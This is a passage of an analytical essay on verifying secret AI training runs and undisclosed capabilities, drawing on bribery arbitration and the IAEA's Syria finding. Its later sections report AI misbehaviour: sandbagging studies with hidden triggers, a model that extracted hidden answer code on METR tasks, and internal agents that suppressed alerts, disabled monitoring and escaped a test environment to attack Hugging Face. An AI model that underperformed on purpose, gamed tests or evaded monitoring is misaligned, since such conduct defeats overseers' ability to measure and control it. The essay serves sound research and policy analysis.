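Evidence about people bears more directly on what a laboratory is using its chips for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals, and interviewing researchers and the people close to them. A laboratory that recruits fifty experts in training large models probably intends to train something, though it may intend to stay within the limit. The paper also suggests monitoring published research, as nuclear inspectors do, but expects this to work mainly against people who break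 the rules openly. Experts who suddenly stop publishing might attract attention, but companies often restrict publication for commercial reasons.

An insider can report facts that outsiders cannot see, such as a model's size and the date training began. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programmes because they are simple and need no new technology. However, they consider the programmes' effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An insider may also be lying or mistaken. In the Laos arbitrations, a man who said he had delivered a bribe could not name the official who took it, and the tribunals did not rely on him. An engineer's report would be much stronger if it included details others could check, such as a delivery of chips that matched a seller's records.

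Another sign, which concerns training directly, would be a publicly available model that matches no reported training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes proposed hardware that would let developers prove which runs they had carried out, so that inspectors could check every public model against the reported runs. If the records were complete, an unmatched model would be strong evidence that somebody had trained it in secret. The check can't reveal a model that its developer keeps private, and a state that hid a run might well keep the model private too.

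### What outsiders can measure

Epoch AI's work illustrates what a well-organised group can learn about a site without access to it. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images. It recognises them by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. It then counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use. Its analysts think about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

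The results are impressive but incomplete. Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is missing because Epoch has concentrated on large sites and on the United States, and because permits are harder to find elsewhere. An investigator who treated absence from the database as evidence of concealment would therefore suspect many ordinary data centres.

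Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful example because Epoch AI had to study it mostly from outside. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* traces the site's development from October 2023, when the land was being cleared. The analysts judged that buildings had started operating when satellite images showed coloured blurs from moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and, in one case, parked cars. They estimated that by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at only 7% of that of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

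The estimate of compute is less certain than the estimate of power. Epoch cannot see the chips, so it infers their type from what Huawei had available at the time. Had it assumed H100s, 170 MW would have implied about 130,000 chips at MIRI's rate of power use, well over 1.5 times Epoch's estimate. Moving fans show that the computers are producing heat, but not whether they are training one large model or several small ones, or answering customers' questions. Epoch acknowledges that even when its analysis of the buildings is good, it sometimes cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it they use.

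It has also produced errors that would matter in a legal case. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. They caught the mistake because the figure was implausible for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. An accused state would be entitled to that explanation, just as EDF's opponents were entitled to an original tape that an expert could examine.

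### Screening 500 sites

Suppose an international body screens every known data centre above 10 MW. MIRI's report on verification mechanisms puts the number at about 500 worldwide. One of them hides a forbidden run. The body has a test, perhaps based on power use and chip deliveries, that detects 90% of forbidden runs and gives a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites. (The error rates are invented, and better than anybody has demonstrated.)

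The test will give about 25 false alarms among the 499 innocent sites and has a 90% chance of flagging the guilty one. A flagged site therefore has about a 3.5% chance of hiding the run (0.9 divided by 25.85). That chance depends on the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, which would put the chance at about 5% for the lowest count and 1.3% for the highest. If the body also had to screen smaller sites, bringing the total to 20,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and the chance would fall below 0.1%.

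More evidence can raise the probability quickly, but only if it is the right kind:

| Evidence about one site | Chance that it hides the run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| One alarm | 3.5% |
| Two alarms from overlapping signs | 6% |
| Two alarms from independent signs | 39% |
| One alarm and an incriminating inspection | 77% |
| Two independent alarms and an incriminating inspection | 98% |
| One alarm and a clean inspection | 0.2% |

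The 39% figure assumes that the second test has the same error rates as the first and that the two tests' false alarms are independent. Only one or two innocent sites would then set off both. In the row for overlapping signs, half of the innocent sites that set off the first alarm also set off the second, so the second alarm adds very little evidence. The inspection in the table detects 95% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites.

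Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, so that combining them narrows the list of candidates. That is reasonable for finding hidden data centres, because a warehouse full of refrigerators may use a lot of power without looking like a data centre. But combining them adds almost nothing when the question is whether a known data centre is training a forbidden model, because every innocent AI data centre shows both signs too. An insider's report would be a better second sign, because an ordinary commercial data centre doesn't usually lead to one.

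An inspection adds so much because inspectors can examine what the computers have done. Baker and colleagues discuss rerunning part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the same result, and checking whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site must have done. Even so, inspectors who know why a site attracted suspicion may be too quick to treat an ambiguous log as confirmation. Giving some teams innocent sites to inspect, without telling any team whether its site is innocent, would show how often this happens.

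The example also assumes that somebody is cheating. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that any of the 500 sites hid a run, a site that set off a single alarm would have about a 0.4% chance of hiding one. A body that screened sites every year could find dozens of suspicious ones even if every state kept its promises.

### Red flags for chip exporters

The United States already uses red flags to prevent forbidden AI training, though not to prove that it has happened. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The guidance gives companies that sell or handle advanced chips a list of 11 red flags, and recommends closer examination of data centres that can power more than 10 MW of servers with advanced chips.

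Some of the red flags resemble those for a corrupt consultant, such as a customer that has almost no online presence, gives a home address for a large order, or will not say where its headquarters are. Others concern the technology. For example, a data centre operator may be unable to confirm that it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is buying. A customer's unwillingness to give a written assurance may also be a red flag.

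As under the American law on foreign bribery, an exporter's obligations depend largely on what it knows. It may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train models for companies headquartered in China, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters not to "self-blind", or avoid learning such facts.

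These red flags are sensible reasons to question a customer, but several would be poor proof of wrongdoing. One applies to customers who had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the export restrictions began. Another applies to customers who had received them before then but whose orders later increased significantly. Together they cover most AI companies that have grown since ChatGPT appeared. A seller who asks too many questions may lose a customer, whereas an international body that treated the same facts as proof might wrongly accuse a state of breaking a treaty.

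The red flags also mostly concern where chips are going. Only a few concern the eventual user, and the exporter normally has to rely on a written promise about training. The guidance does allow the government to act without proving a violation, since the government may put a foreign company on a trade blacklist for acting against American security interests even if the company broke no export rule. A national government can give itself that power more easily than an international body can get it from the states it supervises.

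### The destroyed building in Syria

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers a closer precedent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods as a possible guide for AI. In one case, the agency had to decide what a building had been after Israel bombed it and Syria buried the remains.

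Israel destroyed the building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. The IAEA received allegations that it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it was a military building connected with missiles. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria refused further access. The IAEA set out its reasoning in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

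There were several kinds of evidence. The building's dimensions were similar to those of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, and images taken after the bombing showed what looked like a shielded central hall and a pond for spent fuel. Pipes led from the river to the building and back to a point downstream, as they would if the water were cooling a reactor. Syria said that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but the pipes did not connect to the plant until Syria rebuilt them after the bombing. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution.

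Some of the signs were weaker. The steel at the site was suitable for a reactor but also for other purposes, and the graphite particles were too small for the agency to test their purity. Syria had tried to buy pumps, graphite and a mineral called barite, which the IAEA (2010) had already said could support building a reactor. Syria gave civilian explanations, including that the barite was for hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration.

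In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011) quotes the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, as calling this its "best assessment". According to the report, the IAEA has long accepted that absolute proof is impossible and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences. The agency's governing board then found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to declare the reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

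The agency did not extend the inference to three other sites that were allegedly connected with the reactor. Syria had refused access to those as well, but the agency had too little evidence about what they were and declined to assess them. It did not treat Syria's refusal as a substitute for evidence. The same report dealt with unexplained uranium at a small research reactor, where Syria had eventually provided access and documents. The agency found the new explanation consistent with its samples and returned the matter to routine inspection.

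The circumstantial evidence that the destroyed building was a reactor is convincing, but similar reasoning would reveal less about AI training. A reactor's shielding, cooling channels and fuel pond are rare in other buildings, and uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect a year later. Nothing comparable is visible outside a data centre that has trained a forbidden model. With evidence of the same quality, an AI inspector could show that a destroyed building had been a large data centre, and perhaps estimate its size. But the inspector probably couldn't tell whether it had trained or served a model without records or a witness.

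### Where the comparison with bribery fails

Corruption researchers can examine some known bribes. Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger compared suspect public contracts with apparently clean ones, and the IAEA could compare the Syrian building with reactors of the same type. There are no confirmed secret training runs that broke an international limit, because no such limit is in force, so an estimate that some indicator detects 90% of them would be a guess.

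Researchers could more easily measure how often innocent sites set off each alarm if companies and states let them study data centres with a disclosed use. Epoch has checked its cooling estimates this way against a few sites whose true capacity it learned. Researchers could also test whether anything visible from outside distinguishes a month of training from a month of serving. They would still not know how a state behaves when it has something to hide. In the screening example, these studies would give a good estimate of the 5% but leave the 90% uncertain.

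A state's silence is also harder to interpret than an investor's. An honest investor can usually show arbitrators a consultant's report, but an honest state may have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a military data centre. Suppose that 95% of states hiding a run would refuse an inspection. If 5% of innocent states would also refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by 19. If 60% of innocent states would refuse, it multiplies them by only about 1.6.

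Much of the research on verification aims to lower that 60%. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) studied several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Their group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal system as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. If inspectors could confirm how a state had used its chips without seeing its models or data, an innocent state would have less reason to refuse. The IAEA offered Syria arrangements to protect military information, and Syria's refusal to use them made its secrecy look more suspicious.

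Baker and colleagues mention the option of presuming that a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The Syrian case supports a more limited approach, since the agency used physical evidence to reach its conclusion about one building and reached no conclusion about the other three. A general presumption would be risky for AI until states had a safe way to answer suspicions.

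The largest difference is time. Arbitrators decide whether to award money for something that happened years ago, and a correct decision is useful even if it comes late. The Niko tribunals spent more than two and a half years on their corruption inquiry, and the IAEA reached its finding on Syria almost three years after its visit. A large training run may last a few months. Once it is over, the developer has the model and can copy it, so a ruling two years later might be correct but too late to prevent the harm.

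### Enough proof to inspect and enough to sanction

A 3.5% chance that a site is hiding a run is too low to support a finding against anyone, but the site may be well worth inspecting. Suppose that missing a forbidden run would be 100 times as harmful as a needless inspection. To minimise expected harm, the body should then inspect whenever the probability of a violation exceeds about 1%. In the screening example, it would carry out about 26 inspections and have a 90% chance of visiting the guilty site. If it considered a wrongful sanction three times as bad as a missed one, it would need a 75% probability of a violation before imposing a penalty. One alarm and an incriminating inspection would only just meet that threshold.

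MIRI's draft treaty says that inspecting a site should be "straightforward" once investigators have found that its power use is unusually high. That is plausible if the state has agreed in advance to such visits, but less so if each visit amounts to an accusation, because most of the accused would be innocent. Inspecting some sites at random would make a visit less insulting, and investigators would gradually learn how often each red flag appears at innocent sites.

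The same arithmetic can be dangerous, because somebody could use it to justify severe measures on a small suspicion, arguing that missing a forbidden run that might cause a catastrophe is worse than punishing any number of innocent states. The IAEA said it regretted that Israel bombed the Syrian building before the agency had a chance to establish the facts. But states seldom have to choose between punishment and doing nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which operators switch off chips whose use they cannot verify, and inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. A temporary shutdown could stop a run during the few months it takes, and the operator could restart if the suspicion proved false. A shutdown would still be costly for a company with millions of users, so it should require more evidence than an inspection, but it could require less than a sanction.

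States could also reduce the amount of inference needed through their choice of what to forbid. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that an undeclared building is an AI data centre. If it is, they are 90% sure that it is large enough that the state had to declare it, and if it is that large, they think there is a 50% chance that it has carried out a forbidden run. The run is then only about 43% likely, but the failure to declare the site is about 86% likely, and indirect signs are good at proving that failure. In its finding on Syria, the IAEA similarly had to show that the building was a reactor and that Syria should have declared it, but not that Syria planned to make a weapon.

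An obligation to declare large data centres would not help with a secret run in a declared one. For such cases, the agreement could make refusing an inspection a separate violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The body could then prove the refusal from its own correspondence. States with military data centres would accept this rule only if they trusted the inspectors to keep what they saw secret. The penalty would also have to be severe enough that a state with a forbidden model would not accept it rather than allow an inspection.

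## Whether indirect indicators could prove an undisclosed capability

Once a training run is over, an inspector can only reconstruct what happened. A capability, however, belongs to a model that still exists, so an inspector who obtains the model can give it the task and see whether it succeeds. An arbitrator can't test for a bribe this way. If the model succeeds without cheating, it has the capability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the capability, because the tester may not have tried hard enough.

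Testers can often raise a model's score by giving it clearer instructions, better tools, more time or further training. Researchers call this elicitation, and there is no agreed point at which a tester has done enough of it. Two competent teams can therefore honestly report different scores for the same model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is also very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

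### Ignorance, concealment and underperformance

Suppose a developer must report any model that can break into a well-defended computer network. The developer reports that its model can't, but an outside team then gets the model to do it. An accuser could say that the developer didn't know about the capability, that the developer hid it, or that the model deliberately did badly in the developer's tests.

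| Accusation | What the accuser has to prove | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model had the capability, and tests that the developer had a duty to run would have found it | The developer's test plan and a repeat of its tests |
| Concealment | The model had the capability, the developer knew this when the report was due, and it kept silent or gave a false answer | A dated result in the company's own files |
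| Underperformance | The model could do the task and deliberately did worse in the test | The model's written reasoning, or a large jump in its score after retraining |

Concealing a capability resembles bribery, because someone at the company hides a fact from people entitled to know it, and the accuser has to infer what that person knew. Not knowing about the capability is closer to negligence, because the company had nothing to hide. The two can overlap when a developer suspects that its model has a capability but avoids the test that would confirm it. That developer is like a manager who deliberately avoids learning what his agent did with the money, and a law could treat both as having known.

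If the model deliberately underperforms on tests, the developer may have been deceived too, and nobody at the company need have done anything wrong. But if somebody trained the model to fail the tests, the accusation would again be concealment, along with fabricating evidence.

### Signs that a developer knew more than it reported

As with red flags for bribery, a sign is useful only if it bears on a fact the accuser has to prove. If outside testers get a higher score than the developer reported, that is good evidence that the model has the capability. But all three accusations require proof of the capability, and the score is only weak evidence of what the developer knew.

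Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of developers conceal a reportable capability. Outsiders later beat the reported score for 80% of concealing developers and 40% of honest ones, where the outsiders may simply have newer tools. A higher outside score raises the probability of concealment from 5% to about 10%. Suppose investigators also find a higher score in the company's files, dated before the report. If such documents turn up at half of concealing developers and 1% of honest ones (whose staff may have dismissed the result as an error), whether or not outsiders beat the reported score, the probability rises to about 84%.

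A model's lack of an outside score is not suspicious in itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model late or skip it because METR has limited capacity.

A company may also use a model internally for more than it discloses. For example, it might let an unreleased model run experiments unsupervised while reporting that the model needs constant help. But developers routinely use models before releasing them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 1 August that OpenAI had obtained new mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. A gap of a month between internal use and release is therefore weak evidence of concealment.

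Logs of internal use would be better evidence, but they may be incomplete for reasons unrelated to the company's honesty. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An investigator who finds a gap in such logs therefore has to consider whether an agent, rather than the company, caused it.

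Employees can supply evidence that outside tests lack, because they may know who saw a result and when. They also have reasons to stay quiet. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees are afraid to speak, their silence is weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

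Refusing access to a model may look suspicious, but a regulator may lack access because it never asked. In May 2026 European officials could not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model* reports that the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesman avoided the question of whether the Commission had requested it. Anthropic had already let the British government's AI Security Institute test the model, which a company trying to hide the model's capabilities would be unlikely to do.

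### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

A company can also reveal a capability by publishing a model's output. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

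The release is useful here because the public learned what a model could do without having access to it. It is not evidence of misconduct, since OpenAI announced the results itself and nobody has shown that it had a duty to report them earlier.

The proofs are stronger evidence than a test score because other people can check them without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI has provided proofs of about 42% of the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The title gives the lower count of 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error. It also revised another fourteen. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to decide whether it is new and important. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion"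 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

A valid proof shows that the model succeeded at least once, but not how often it fails. Willison noticed this gap in August, when OpenAI published ten results without saying how many problems it had tried. In October OpenAI gave a total, which works out to roughly one family for every eleven problems. That ratio isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI also withheld the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

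Such a release is almost worthless as a sign of concealment, because open companies publish this kind of work too. In February, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an unreleased model disproved a well-known geometric conjecture in May, and that the company continues to test models on open problems during development. Axios reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced mathematical advances.

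If OpenAI had previously told a regulator that none of its models could solve open research problems, the released manuscripts would contradict that report, and their dates would help show what the company knew when it filed the report. Without such a statement, the manuscripts don't contradict anything. A company that wanted to hide a capability could also publish the model's work under its employees' names, and outsiders would then see only an unexplained rise in staff productivity.

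### One model with three scores

An AI capability may have no agreed size, unlike a payment in a bribery case, which has an amount even if nobody knows what it was for. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve to predict how likely the model is to complete tasks of a given length.

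The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
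| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law required developers to report any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, OpenAI would have nothing to report under METR's usual method but would have to report the model under either alternative. An accuser could call the lower figure concealment, and OpenAI could reply that it had followed the evaluator's normal practice. Evidence about anyone's honesty would not settle the dispute, because the two sides would disagree about what to measure.

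How to score a model that steals the answer to a programming test depends partly on the purpose of the law. Counting the theft as success would exaggerate the model's programming skill, since it hasn't shown that it can write the software. But under a law concerned with hacking, the theft might count as a demonstration of the ability the law was meant to catch. Lawmakers would have to choose a scoring rule before the test, since otherwise a developer or an accuser could choose the one that suits its case.

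METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That judgement is reasonable, but it would be weak evidence against a developer accused of withholding results. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

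### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call a model's deliberate underperformance "sandbagging." Sandbagging undermines direct testing because the model inspectors have obtained may itself produce misleading results.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is sceptical about whether they do so of their own accord. It points out that in one well-known experiment the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. In another, they gave the model a goal and told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. These experiments show that a model can underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests, so an investigator who suspects sandbagging has no good base rate to start from.

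One possible sign of an undisclosed capability is a test score lower than guessing would produce. On a test of 100 questions with four possible answers each, somebody who guesses will get about 25 right, and 10 or fewer only about once in 7,300 attempts. Anyone who scores that low has probably recognised the correct answers and avoided them. Forensic neuropsychologists use such tests to identify people who are pretending not to know. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this on small language models that had been told to underperform, but did not find the expected pattern. Instead, the models tended to favour answers in certain positions, and a model that always chose the first answer would score about 25, the same as a guesser.

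Investigators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one experiment, *Propensities Please* (2026) counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong and a second model, after reading the full transcript, judged the error deliberate. The paper notes that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misconduct because the tester has to compare the result with the model's true ability, which may be unknown. The written reasoning can substitute for that comparison only if the model states its intention there.

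*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct trial of detection. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they underperformed unless the input contained a hidden trigger. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had made them. After an initial 160 hours spent reading the models' transcripts, varying the instructions it gave them and examining their internal activity, the second team judged only one of the five correctly. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

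The testers then received 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They judged two out of five correctly, still worse than tossing a coin. They caught the sandbagging model they had previously missed, became less confident that the other was sandbagging, and continued to suspect two honest models. Taylor and colleagues think the testers would have done better with more time, but caution that ten models (including five from a practice round) and a single team of testers are too few to give a general error rate. The first team had deliberately built its models to deceive, as a dishonest developer might, so the results may also understate how well testers could detect models that learn to deceive by accident.

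In the same research, training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator may therefore be able to measure what a model can do without being able to prove sandbagging, but only if it can train the model. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) distinguishes methods that need the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from methods that use only its answers. Outsiders who can only send questions to a model over the internet have to use the second kind.

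METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. That is a sensible reason to investigate further, but a model whose behaviour had improved would give the same results. METR thinks that distinguishing improvement from concealment requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

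### Compulsory questions in Europe and California

The European Union has the clearest legal power to demand an explanation. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the riskiest ones to test them and report serious incidents. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission sent its first requests for information later that month. Each request must state its legal basis, the information required and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, and it can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient.

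This goes further than an arbitrator's power to draw an adverse inference, because a misleading answer is itself a violation. If the Commission asks whether any internal test scored above a certain level, a single document can later prove the answer false, and the Commission would not need to work out why the company left the result out of an earlier report. A vague question would be much less useful, since the company could answer it truthfully without mentioning the test.

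One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other, which went to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The legal duties may be harder to apply to models that a company keeps for its own use, because those duties depend partly on when a company put a model on the market.

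Some US states have their own disclosure laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The duty to send summaries may not help if the developer never made an assessment. The accuser must then again work out whether the developer hid a capability or did not know about it.

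California's main dispute with OpenAI so far rests on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its agents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations.

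The attorney general also alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. Even if true, that would not prove concealment, because OpenAI itself had published hundreds of results from an unreleased model. The alleged refusal to answer is more relevant, but it concerns incidents rather than capabilities, and a company facing a lawsuit may withhold details on its lawyers' advice. If a court ordered OpenAI to produce specific test records, any further silence would be stronger evidence of concealment.

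### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working inside a company could see dated test results instead of inferring that they exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him by giving evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since offered quite different terms.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's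 other evaluators have less access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't choose its examiner.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the critic Sydney Von Arx says that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Apollo may also ask to speak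 to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

These arrangements are poorly suited to finding a concealed capability. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and that OpenAI concedes this is narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi adds that another evaluator, Transluce, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones most likely to have an unreported capability. He also objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

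Apollo's terms, which he quotes, also limit how it can use what an employee tells it. Apollo may publish an employee's claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the employee had said. An innocent company might also decline if the employee was mistaken.
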